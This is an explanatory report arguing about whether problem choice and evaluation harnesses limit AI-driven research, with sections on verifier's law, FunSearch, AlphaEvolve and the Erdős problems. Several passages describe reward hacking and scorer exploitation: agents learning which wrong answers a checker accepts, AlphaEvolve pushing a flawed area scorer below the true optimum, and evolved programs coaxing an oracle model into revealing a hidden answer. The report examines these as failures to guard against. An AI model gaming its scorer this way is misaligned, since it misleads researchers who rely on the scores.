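# Problem selection and evaluation harnesses as the binding constraint on AI-driven research

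## The claim and the terms it needs

In AI-driven research, a language model does much of the work as an agent, which means it repeatedly uses a tool, reads the output and picks its next step. Such agents now write and run experiments, search for algorithms and prove theorems. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, counts proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and of problems of similar stature among the recent results. As this work gets easier, researchers have begun to ask what still holds progress back. A common answer is the supply of good problems to work on and of reliable ways to tell whether a proposed solution is right. Solutions are usually checked with an evaluation harness, which is the software, data and rules used to run a candidate result and score or check it.

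Different people arrived at different halves of that answer. The mathematician Tao (2026) said that identifying a promising problem is now the scarce resource, and Braverman's essay is about mathematicians deciding for themselves which mathematics should exist. On evaluation, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* that "feedback architecture, not generation capacity, is the central bottleneck" in automated research. Their argument covers only search within a problem that someone has already declared, so it leaves open where the problem came from.

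The claim has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form holds that once agents can carry out the steps of research, problems and evaluation harnesses are the only scarce inputs. A laboratory with plenty of both would then gain almost nothing from more computing power, more staff or a better model. The weak form holds only that problems and harnesses are scarcer, relative to other inputs, than they were before. The strong form would be false if, in even one field, money spent on another input produced more results than money spent on problems or harnesses. The weak form could still be true in that case, but testing it requires a comparison over time, and evidence about today's agents covers only the later period.

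### What agents now do

This report divides research into four kinds of work: choosing a problem and stating it precisely, generating candidate answers, checking whether they are correct, and judging whether a correct answer was worth having. AI agents do a much larger share of some kinds than of others.

Generation is furthest along. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. Anthropic also tests each Claude release by asking it to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code had, so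 the comparison with a person is more informative. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) reports high accuracy on theoretical-physics problems with checkable answers, some of which might until recently have served as a young researcher's first project.

Some kinds of research output are easier to check than others. In mathematics, a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, returns a verdict or an error trace within seconds. Code can be checked with tests and automated review. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its codebase, and a retrospective analysis of past incidents on its website suggested that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey that takes research stage by stage, finds automatic grading most credible for coding and execution, where a grader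 can check whether a program runs or whether a result matches a held-out number. It reports that at other stages, agents can often produce a piece of research before the field has a reliable way to judge it.

People still make most of the decisions about what to research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction. That fraction would be small even if agents made every decision, because a decision takes a sentence and a training script takes thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is stronger evidence. Anthropic reports much the same, and adds that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can follow up. If so, the constraint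 there is choosing among ideas rather than generating them.

In the runs that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes, however, people set a scope and the agents found their own problems within it. *Infinity Machine* (2026) goes further and has a system supply both of the supposedly scarce inputs, problem selection and the evaluation harness. In its autonomous mode, an agent starts from a research goal in plain text, searches problem catalogues and the literature, picks one problem, and confirms that it is still open. The agent then writes the whole task: the current record and its source, a problem statement, a starting solution, at least four calibration cases with known outcomes, and a verifier, the part of an evaluation harness that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. Ordinary software then runs the verifier on the calibration cases with the network switched off. Valid cases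 must reproduce their stated values, and invalid ones must fail or score no better than the starting solution. The scoring range must also extend past the current record so that a new record can register. An adversarial audit follows these checks.

This is good evidence that a machine can build a small harness. It is weaker evidence that a machine can choose problems. The default goal admits only problems where the record to beat is a concrete construction or value that software can check exactly, so whoever wrote the goal had already done the hard part of choosing.

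That leaves the question of worth. When the *TheoPhysEval* team asked agents for new physics problems, the agents dwelt on details that a human might find uninteresting. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote, and so did AI reviewers. Models may be better at judging research than doing it, but with only two papers, both bad, the team could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognized bad work or would reject everything.

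People use "research taste" for two different abilities, which Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. One is judging a proposal that somebody has already made, which is a kind of checking, and researchers can test how well a model does it. The other is deciding what the candidate questions should be and noticing when a question is no longer worth answering. This comes before any checking, because a checker takes the question as given. Cao and Yang (2026) make a related distinction in *Beyond Fixed Representations*. Some verdicts are only delayed. A drug candidate may need years of trials, but everyone knows what success would look like. For a new concept such as entropy, there may be no evaluator at the time that could score it, because much of its value lies in later work that nobody can yet describe. Advice to build a better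 harness is therefore sensible for the drug but of little use for the concept.

### What makes a constraint bind

An input is the binding constraint if a little more of it would raise output while more of the other inputs would not. The cleanest case has inputs that cannot stand in for one another. Suppose a group generates enough good candidates to support *G* results a week and can check enough to support *C*. Then

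output = min(*G*, *C*)

If *G* is 20 and *C* is 1, output is 1. Raising *G* to 40 leaves output at 1, while raising *C* to 2 doubles it. Ties aside, only one input binds at a time, and once a group relieves that constraint, the next-scarcest input becomes the binding one. This is awkward for the strong form of the claim, which names two binding constraints. The strong form can still hold if problems and harnesses count as a single input, because neither is useful without the other, or if problems bind in some fields and harnesses in others.

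Real inputs can partly replace each other. A group short of checkers can run an agent many times and keep the answers on which the runs agree. A group with poor judgement about problems can attempt everything on a list. Economists measure how far such replacement goes by the elasticity of substitution, σ, and for two inputs of equal weight the standard formula is

output = (½*G*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

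Suppose both inputs start at 1, giving an output of 1, and generation then increases a hundredfold while the other input stays fixed. With no substitution (σ = 0), output stays at 1. With σ = ½, it rises to 1.98 and can never pass 2, however much generation grows. With σ = 2, it rises to about 30. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1, and the fixed input sets a ceiling on output only when they are complements.

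"Binding" is a matter of degree here. After that hundredfold increase in generation, if σ = ½, 1% more checking raises output by 0.99% and 1% more generation raises it by 0.01%, so checking is the binding constraint for practical purposes. If σ = 2, more generation still raises output more than checking does, by 0.91% against 0.09%. The claim therefore requires that checking be hard to replace, as well as that agents produce a great deal and people check little.

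Researchers have estimated σ for research, but for other inputs. Chen and colleagues describe work by Whitfill and Wu on computing power and researchers' labour at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu found that the two inputs were substitutes in one model but complements in another, which accounted for the size of the largest training runs. Problems and harnesses are harder to count than chips or staff, so estimates for them are unlikely to be clearer.

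### One week's arithmetic

Suppose a group's agents produce 1,000 candidate results a week, of which 2% are correct. The 20 correct ones look no different from the rest. People can check 50 candidates a week, picked at random, so on average they find one correct result. If the agents produce twice as many candidates at the same accuracy, 40 will be correct, but the people checking 50 will still find only one on average.

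Doubling the *quality* of generation, so that a model got 4% right instead of 2%, would double the yield with no change in the checking. "Generation is no longer scarce" can therefore be true of the volume of output even if skilled generation is still scarce.

With a perfect automatic checker, the group can check all 1,000 candidates and find all 20 correct results. If one problem in ten matters, two of those results are useful. Generating more candidates now helps again, since 2,000 would yield 40 correct results, four of them useful, but only while there are new problems to work on. After that, the agents re-solve old problems, and the group has to choose better problems to get more useful results. If every problem mattered, the original 1,000 candidates would yield 20 useful results.

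The choice of problem already multiplied the group's output when people did the checking, but the slow checking made this harder to notice. The group got one useful result every ten weeks, and choosing perfectly would have raised that to one a week.

Automatic checkers are rarely perfect, and even a small error rate can make a large share of the accepted candidates wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are correct, and a checker accepts all 20 but also accepts 1% of the 980 wrong ones. On average it accepts 9.8 wrong candidates, which is 33% of the 29.8 it accepts in total.

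The share of acceptances that are wrong depends on how rare correct answers are. If 20% of candidates were correct, fewer than 4% of acceptances would be wrong. If 0.2% were correct, which is closer to the rate expected on a hard open problem, 83% would be wrong. Keeping the share to 5% in the original example would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Harder problems therefore need stricter checkers, and a harness that worked well on last year's problems may be useless on harder ones this year.

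A checker that lets some wrong results through is still very useful if people review what it passes. It passes 30 candidates a week and people can check 50, so they find all 20 correct results. Human review becomes the limit again only when generation reaches about 1,700 candidates a week.

The 1% is also unlikely to stay at 1%. If an agent submits a hundred variants of a wrong answer and the checker's errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the checker accepts at least one. An agent that learns from the verdicts can find the kind of wrong answer the checker accepts and produce more of it. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

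### Verifier's law

Why agents do so much better at some research tasks than at others has a popular explanation in Jason Wei (2025), *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to verify. For some tasks the two efforts are about equal, as with adding two 900-digit numbers, and for others the asymmetry runs backwards: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, and it would take years to learn whether it is good for people. Wei's law is that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, with the corollary that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task verifiable in this sense:

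1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely (low noise).
5. Solutions to a single problem can be ranked by degree, beyond pass and fail.

In the example above, human checking failed on speed and scale, and the leaky checker failed on noise.

The law concerns training, where a model attempts many tasks and is adjusted according to how its attempts score. Researchers usually want the answer to one unsolved problem. Wei connects the two by pointing out that overfitting is acceptable in that case. A system can optimise as hard as possible against the check for that problem, and if it finds a solution, it doesn't matter whether the method generalises.

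Wei's evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks were easy to verify, and AI has now solved most of them. But Wei also observes that benchmarks without the first four properties would have had trouble becoming popular. There are therefore few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, and we can't tell how much worse AI would have done on them. This evidence doesn't support the word "proportional". The direction of the effect is easier to believe, since a search that gets thousands of informative verdicts a day has an obvious advantage over one that gets two.

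The essay's most useful point for the claim about scarce inputs, though not its main one, is that work done beforehand can make a task easier to check. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition problem, and a programmer with good test cases can judge a solution without reading the code. Sometimes the preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player" but does not cover every correct answer. Because verifiability is partly something people build, a harness is an *input* that takes work to produce and can be in short supply, rather than a fixed property of the field.

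It also means that the two inputs in the claim are not independent. If some questions are easier to check, researchers who want to use AI will drift towards them. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls this the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant. It cites Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while AI adoption narrowed the range of topics studied by 4.63%. The narrowing is modest, and much of the AI used in those papers must be older and simpler than research agents. But it is what we would expect if the available harnesses determine which problems researchers choose.

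In April 2025, three months before Wei's essay, Shunyu Yao's *The Second Half* reached a similar conclusion from the history of the field. Yao argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, had begun to generalise, so that one recipe could handle software engineering, creative writing and olympiad mathematics. Once a single recipe solves most tasks that come with a score, researchers gain less from devising better training methods, and their work shifts from solving problems to defining them. "Evaluation becomes more important than training," Yao wrote. Yao's complaint was partly that existing tests no longer resembled practical use. A typical benchmark runs 500 tasks independently and averages the results, whereas people at work do one task after another and carry over what they learned.

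Yao was writing about how to evaluate AI *systems*, while the claim about research depends on how to evaluate *results*. A benchmark of a thousand solved physics problems measures a model well but cannot check the answer to an unsolved problem. Evaluating a system also evaluates a research result mainly in machine learning, where the result may be a better model and its benchmark score is the check.

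### Two things called a harness

"Harness" has two meanings in this literature, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) defines both. An evaluation harness is the infrastructure that runs a test from end to end, which includes setting the tasks, recording the steps, grading the outputs and adding up the scores. An agent harness, or scaffold, is the software that turns a model into an agent by handling its inputs and tool calls. Claude Code, which many engineers use to operate Claude, is an agent harness. Chen and colleagues use "harness" in this second sense.

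The difference matters because a better evaluation harness improves checking, while a better agent harness improves generation, which the strong form assumes is already plentiful. A result that owes its success to clever scaffolding is therefore evidence against the strong form, even if its author credits "the harness".

Researchers disagree about how much scaffolding matters. Chen and colleagues point to controlled studies of automated program search in which success depended heavily on factors such as how a system splits its budget between many shallow attempts and a few deep ones. Bisht and colleagues cite work by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in task success and the scaffold for 1.5%. The tasks differ, and both findings may be right for the tasks studied.

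Evaluation harnesses also reject good work, an error that the arithmetic above left out. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. In another benchmark, the tests required a script to be at a particular file path that the task had never mentioned. Anthropic advises that when a strong model scores zero over many trials, the most likely cause is a flawed task, and that a good task is one where two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Meeting that standard takes most of the work of stating the problem properly, so writing the problem and writing the check are often the same job.

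A harness may also have to both steer a search and certify its result, and these requirements can conflict. He and colleagues separate the signal used for steering from the verdict used for certification. Steering requires a score that is easy to compute after every attempt, while certification requires evidence that the search could not have optimised against. In their example, MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, agents choose their final entry using a validation score they can see. If they had been able to choose the entry that scored best on the hidden test, the share of competitions in which they won medals would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. Giving them the hidden test would not be a legitimate way to achieve that gain, because they could then optimise against the test and it could no longer certify the result.

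### Other candidates for the scarce input

Three other candidates for the binding constraint recur: computing power, physical experiments and human review. OpenAI calls computing power a gating factor that may grow in importance as other bottlenecks ease. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of the scientists said they have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Anthropic says human review has become a new bottleneck in its own engineering as agents write more code than people can read.

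The last two are partly disagreements about what counts as an evaluation harness. The claim has content only if a harness is something people can build once and then run cheaply many times. Defenders of the strong form could count laboratory synthesis and code review as parts of the harness, since both check candidates. But "build a better harness" would then include hiring chemists, and no one could use the claim to decide where to spend money next.

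## Program search with an automatic scorer: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, rely on evaluation harnesses that people build once and can then easily run many times. Both carry out program search, in which a person writes code to score candidates, a language model writes candidate programs, and the highest-scoring programs become the starting material for the next round. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch for problems that are hard to solve but easy to evaluate, the asymmetry that verifier's law describes.

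### How the search works

FunSearch runs in a cycle:

1. A person writes a function that scores a candidate, and a starting program, which can be trivial.
2. The system picks two programs from its database, favouring high scores and short code. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, and the language model writes the next version.
3. The system runs the new program on a set of inputs and scores the output. It throws away programs that crash, run out of time or produce something invalid.
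4. The remaining programs go into the database with their scores, and the cycle starts again from step 2.

FunSearch does not retrain the model during the search, so all the progress accumulates in the database. A search that only edits its best program can get stuck on one that no small change improves, so FunSearch keeps several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours, it wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island.

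Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew about a million samples from a model they chose for speed over quality. They found that the exact choice of model made little difference, as long as it had been trained on enough code.

### The cap set problem

The best-known FunSearch result concerns the problem of finding the largest cap set. A cap set is a collection of vectors, each a list of *n* numbers that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors sum to zero. The vectors are added entry by entry modulo 3 (so 1 + 2 = 0). Geometrically, this means that no three vectors lie on a line.

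In two dimensions there are nine vectors, and the largest cap set has four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding (2,2) would complete a line with (0,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors and far too many subsets to check them all. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to six dimensions.

The scorer for this problem only has to count the vectors in the set. The researchers also supplied a skeleton, a fixed piece of program around the part that evolves. The skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the vector with the highest priority that doesn't create a line. The model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. Fawzi, one of the system's authors, calls a good skeleton crucial in the slides *FunSearch* (2026). One reason is that the output is always a valid cap set, whatever priorities the model proposes.

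The starting program gives every vector the same priority. If the skeleton takes tied vectors in counting order, it selects exactly the vectors made of 0s and 1s, and in eight dimensions there are 2⁸ = 256 of these. The record before FunSearch was 496. FunSearch reached 512, though in only four of 140 runs.

The maximum size of a cap set grows roughly like *C*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of dimensions. Before FunSearch, mathematicians knew that *C* lay between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch looked for "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones, and first raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, in four groups of three. They restricted the search to sets with that kind of symmetry, which made the search space much smaller, and raised the bound to 2.2202. The total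 increase from 2.2180 was the largest in 20 years and closed about 0.4% of the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

People chose the problem and replaced it with a better one halfway through. They were well placed to choose because Jordan Ellenberg, one of FunSearch's authors, had co-written the paper that proved the upper bound of 2.756.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison of the two systems. FunSearch evolves one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and each evaluation must finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any language, and an evaluation can run for hours on specialised chips. It needs thousands of model samples, while FunSearch used millions. Unlike FunSearch, it also gets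 better results from better models.

AlphaEvolve's first showcase was matrix multiplication. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that it matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes, improved on it for 14, and fell short for two. The most prominent improvement was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Strassen's method twice takes 49. Used recursively on large matrices, the new method needs about *n*^2.792 operations, compared with *n*^2.807 for Strassen's. Other methods already had lower exponents for very large matrices, and *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) later applied AlphaEvolve to that line of work.

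Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, low-level routines for matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiler-generated code as applications. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses it to search for faster ways to compute on encrypted data on Google's own chips. The evaluator compiles and ranks each candidate program, and only correct, high-ranking ones go back into the pool.

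FunSearch had already made a large gain of this kind on a practical task, packing items into as few bins as possible when they arrive one at a time. On simulated streams of 100,000 items, the standard "best fit" rule used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. Engineers know beforehand that problems like these are worth solving, because fewer bins or a faster routine will save money.

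### Sixty-seven problems

The study by Georgiev, Tao and two colleagues is the best evidence on how broadly the method works across mathematics. They took 67 problems from the literature, some solved and some open, most of which ask for the best possible value of some quantity. They reported every problem they tried, even those they attempted only briefly, so readers can compare the number of successes with the total number of problems tried.

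According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases and matched it in 36, which leaves eight where it did worse. The 23 cases don't give a success rate on open problems, because a match was the best possible result where mathematicians had already proved the optimum. On several famous conjectures, a match means that the search found the known extreme example and no counterexample.

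Some of the improvements were:

| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere of the same size, in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Volume of a solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes | about 1.77 | at least 1.81 |
| A constant that governs routing around a ring-shaped network (higher is better) | 1.1 | 1.119 |
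| An exponent that compares sums and differences of sets of whole numbers (higher is better) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 |

Some of these records have since been beaten. For example, after the first announcement, other mathematicians raised the exponent in the last row to 1.173077, using methods closer to the earlier human constructions.

For most problems the authors used what they call search mode, in which each evolved program is itself a search procedure. The program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and is scored by the best construction it finds. Calling a language model is slow, while scoring a construction is often very fast, so having the model propose constructions one by one wastes time. In search mode, a single call to the model can start a search through millions of candidates.

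In generalizer mode, a program must instead handle a problem at every size, and the scorer averages its results over many sizes. This mode produced one of the study's most elaborate results, on finite-field Kakeya sets, which are sets in a finite number system that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions. A second system, Deep Think, proved that it worked and derived a formula for its size, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a form the proof assistant Lean could check. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the authors checked it by hand.

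### What was scarce

Preparing a problem took the team no more than a few hours on average. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have needed a few months to get any one of the results, and that the team, though not experts in many of the fields, got comparable results in "a day or two".

This is weaker evidence that harnesses are easy to build than it seems, because the literature had already supplied a precise quantity and a record to beat for most of these problems. Much of the work of stating them was therefore done. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the search to valid solutions. Details of an experiment often become clear only after the first results come back.

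Georgiev and colleagues also found an input that the strong form of the claim leaves out. They could hold the problem and the scorer fixed, change only the advice in the prompt, and get much better results:

- On one problem about sets in a finite plane with *q*² points, the unaided search found sets smaller than the whole plane by only about *q* log *q* points. When the authors told it that a saving of about *q*^(3/2) was possible, without saying how, it found such sets.
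- The Erdős discrepancy problem asks for long sequences of +1s and −1s that stay balanced in a certain sense. The search reached length 200 without help, and 380 in the same time once the authors suggested sequences with a multiplicative pattern. The optimum is 1,160.
- On a problem about sets of whole numbers whose differences cover a range, AlphaEvolve beat the record only after the authors gave it code for a known family of such sets.

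The authors report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when used by someone who knew the subject. If so, knowledge of where to look was still scarce after the problem and the scorer were in place. A person can state all three of these problems completely without expert advice, so there is reason to count the advice separately from the problem statement.

The quality of the model also mattered on some problems. On one of the easier ones, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, for a few dollars in total. The larger model needed about half as many calls, but cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On the harder problem about sets in a finite plane, the small model could not produce the most elaborate constructions. The model's ability to generate good candidates still limited results there, which weakens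 the case for the strong form of the claim that problem selection and evaluation harnesses are the binding constraint.

### When the search exploits the scorer

A program search raises whatever score the scorer computes. Georgiev and colleagues describe several cases where that score did not quite measure what they wanted.

One of the problems concerns triangles in large graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of the pairs. The goal is to find the smallest fraction of triples that can form triangles in a graph with a fraction ρ of all possible edges. Razborov had already proved the answer, so the test was whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. Each program produced 100 graphs, and each graph gave one point on a chart of triangle density against edge density. The scorer joined neighbouring points on the chart with straight lines and measured the area underneath, giving better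 scores to smaller areas.

The search soon reached a calculated area below the true minimum, because the points were joined by straight lines, which can run below the true curve where it bulges upwards. For example, the minimum triangle density is 0 at ρ = 1/2 and 2/9, or about 0.222, at ρ = 2/3. Halfway between, at ρ = 7/12, a straight line gives 0.111, while Razborov's formula gives 0.119. The search had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

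To repair the scorer, the authors used two facts about every large graph. Removing edges never creates triangles, and adding edges raises the triangle density by at most three times the rise in edge density. From each point, the new scorer therefore drew a flat line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and counted only the area below all the lines. With the two points above, the value at 7/12 becomes 0.222. That is a poor estimate, but no choice of graphs can push it below the true value. With the new scorer, the search converged on the correct curve.

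The researchers caught this flaw because they knew the right answer. On an open problem, they could have mistaken a score slightly better than the true optimum for a discovery.

The scorer for the first problem the team tried, which asked for a function with certain properties, had another flaw. It estimated integrals numerically, and the search always ended with a wildly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong. These scores were impossibly high, so they too were easy to spot. The authors did not return to this problem, but they say they would now allow only step functions with fixed steps, which had worked on similar problems.

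In a third experiment, evolved programs had to guess a hidden mathematical function and could put simple questions to a cheap language model that knew it. The best programs phrased a question so that the model revealed the function in its answer. The researchers then limited the model to answering "yes" or "no". This prevented it from revealing the function, but it often answered wrongly, so the scores became noisier.

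For other problems, the team anticipated numerical errors in scoring. When they searched for cylinders that all touch one another, they required every contact to fall inside a box of fixed size, because rounding errors could otherwise make nearly parallel cylinders appear to touch. For some bounds, they compared a fast scorer using ordinary computer arithmetic with a slower one using exact fractions.

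An accurate score can also mislead. One problem is to determine how small a set's collections of sums and products can both be as the set grows. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found examples slightly better than the best known growth rate. The authors studied the construction and concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the numbers and would vanish for larger ones. The scorer had measured those cases accurately, but no finite test can settle a question about growth without limit.

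### What a score can reach

The search also depends on how well the score distinguishes among candidates that fail. For the touching cylinders, the obvious score is the number of pairs that touch, but a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster because it improves as two cylinders move closer, even before they touch. AlphaEvolve found a near-exact arrangement of seven cylinders in two hours. The earlier proof that seven is possible took months of computing time, but AlphaEvolve's arrangement still needs a rigorous proof.

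The scorer also determines which part of a problem the search can work on. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on the number of spheres that can touch a central one to 593, which a single arrangement is enough to prove. The best upper bound is 868. Lowering it takes an argument about every possible arrangement, and the researchers had no framework for using AlphaEvolve to get strong bounds of that kind. The last problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest tiles that cover a grid in a certain way. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for every grid whose side is a perfect square, but it could not attempt the harder part of the problem, which is proving that no tiling uses fewer tiles.

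A failed search is weak evidence that the object sought does not exist. AlphaEvolve found no arrangement of eight touching cylinders, which the authors take as a hint that seven is the maximum. But it also missed sequences for the Erdős problem that mathematicians know to exist.

Program search can find some impossibility proofs, however, because mathematicians have found ways to turn them into objects that a program can search for. In sphere packing, a function with the right properties proves that no packing can be denser than a certain value. AlphaEvolve has searched for such functions, with competitive results. Fawzi describes another example, in which writing a polynomial minus some number as a sum of squares proves that the polynomial never falls below that number. Fawzi and Mostafa Taheri use program search to find compact proofs of this kind. The main limit is therefore whether somebody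 has found a form of proof that a program can score. Finding one takes mathematical insight, which nobody yet has for many questions.

Explanations are harder still, because a score doesn't show why a construction works. In Georgiev and colleagues' study, people supplied most of the explanations after looking at the output. In one case, the researchers thought they knew the complete set of values for which a certain inequality about polynomials holds, and tried to confirm it with AlphaEvolve. The search found that the set was slightly larger. The researchers recognised this as a new problem, traced the difference to a condition they had overlooked, and proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

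### Models that write the scorer

If people are slow to write scorers, models might write them. *Materials science in the era of large language models* describes an early example, Eureka, in which a language model wrote reward functions for training simulated robots and revised them based on how the trained robots performed. Its reward functions worked better than those written by experts on a large majority of tasks. But the simulation still measured success in terms such as how long a robot stayed upright, and the model did not choose those measures.

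The 2026 system *Infinity Machine* goes further because its agent both chooses a problem and writes the verifier, but it too relies on test cases with known outcomes to catch a bad verifier. Both systems spare people the work of writing a scorer, which may save only a few hours per problem in mathematics but would help much more for the experts who spent months adjusting their rewards. Neither system gives a measurable answer to a question that lacks one.

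He and colleagues relax the limit by steering the search with something other than the final score. In a simulated physics world, their agent checked after each experiment whether anything new had happened and which conditions it had not yet tried, and it discovered a hidden physical law. Agents that optimised a score failed because they kept fitting the data they already had and did not try new conditions. This is one simulated setting, but it suggests that a search can make progress even when it rarely gets a final verdict, provided someone finds a useful measure of partial progress.

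The search software is now easy to get. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Its developers used problems that others had already chosen and made scorable, so the comparison supports the weak form of the claim, that other groups can now reproduce much of the rest once they have the problems and scorers.

Later AI systems have also produced results on problems where the goal is not to increase a number. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results from OpenAI's internal Astra model, including the existence of non-sofic groups and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues had placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because they saw no way to give an unfinished proof a sufficiently informative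 score.

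## Lists of open problems in mathematics

Unfinished proofs are hard to score, so AI companies often use a simpler method than program search. They give a model many open problems and see which ones it solves. The problems must already be clearly stated, and the best-known source is a website that one mathematician built for his own use.

### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in letters and in more than 1,000 papers, often with a cash prize. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them online in early 2023, starting with a couple of hundred. By August 2026 the collection had 1,217 problems, 565 solved and 652 open. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how it became a test for AI.

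Much of Bloom's work went into clarifying the problem statements. Erdős had often phrased questions ambiguously, so Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Each entry also gives the problem's status, and since August 2025 readers have been able to comment, which gave claimed proofs an audience. When Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service, posted partial progress on a problem in November 2025, Terence Tao objected the same day and then conceded that the argument was right.

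The subject matter also helped, because most of the problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models did well early on. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave part of the reason in an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. A model looking for a counterexample to an inequality can write code to try cases, but for some conjectures in algebraic geometry, probably no code would help.

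The status of a problem was the least reliable part of its entry, because "open" meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The model had found the results in existing papers, and OpenAI staff deleted or revised their posts, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems marked open. It found new solutions to four and forgotten solutions in the literature to nine others.

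New solutions came soon afterwards. On 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve another problem, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. In March, Tao told the podcaster Patel in the interview *Terence Tao* that AI had helped to solve about 50 of some 1,100 problems within a few months. Bloom had marked 111 problems as solved in the 20 months to August 2025, or five to six a month, and some of those changes only recorded an old proof. Almost all of the 50 solved with AI's help had next to no literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and the solutions combined an obscure technique with another known result.

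Progress then stalled. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem in the collection, and they turned up only minor observations and old solutions. He expected a few more problems to be solved when the models next improved. In May, a second Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved nine of 353 open problems, and OpenAI announced a counterexample to one of the best-known Erdős conjectures. OpenAI followed with three more solutions in August.

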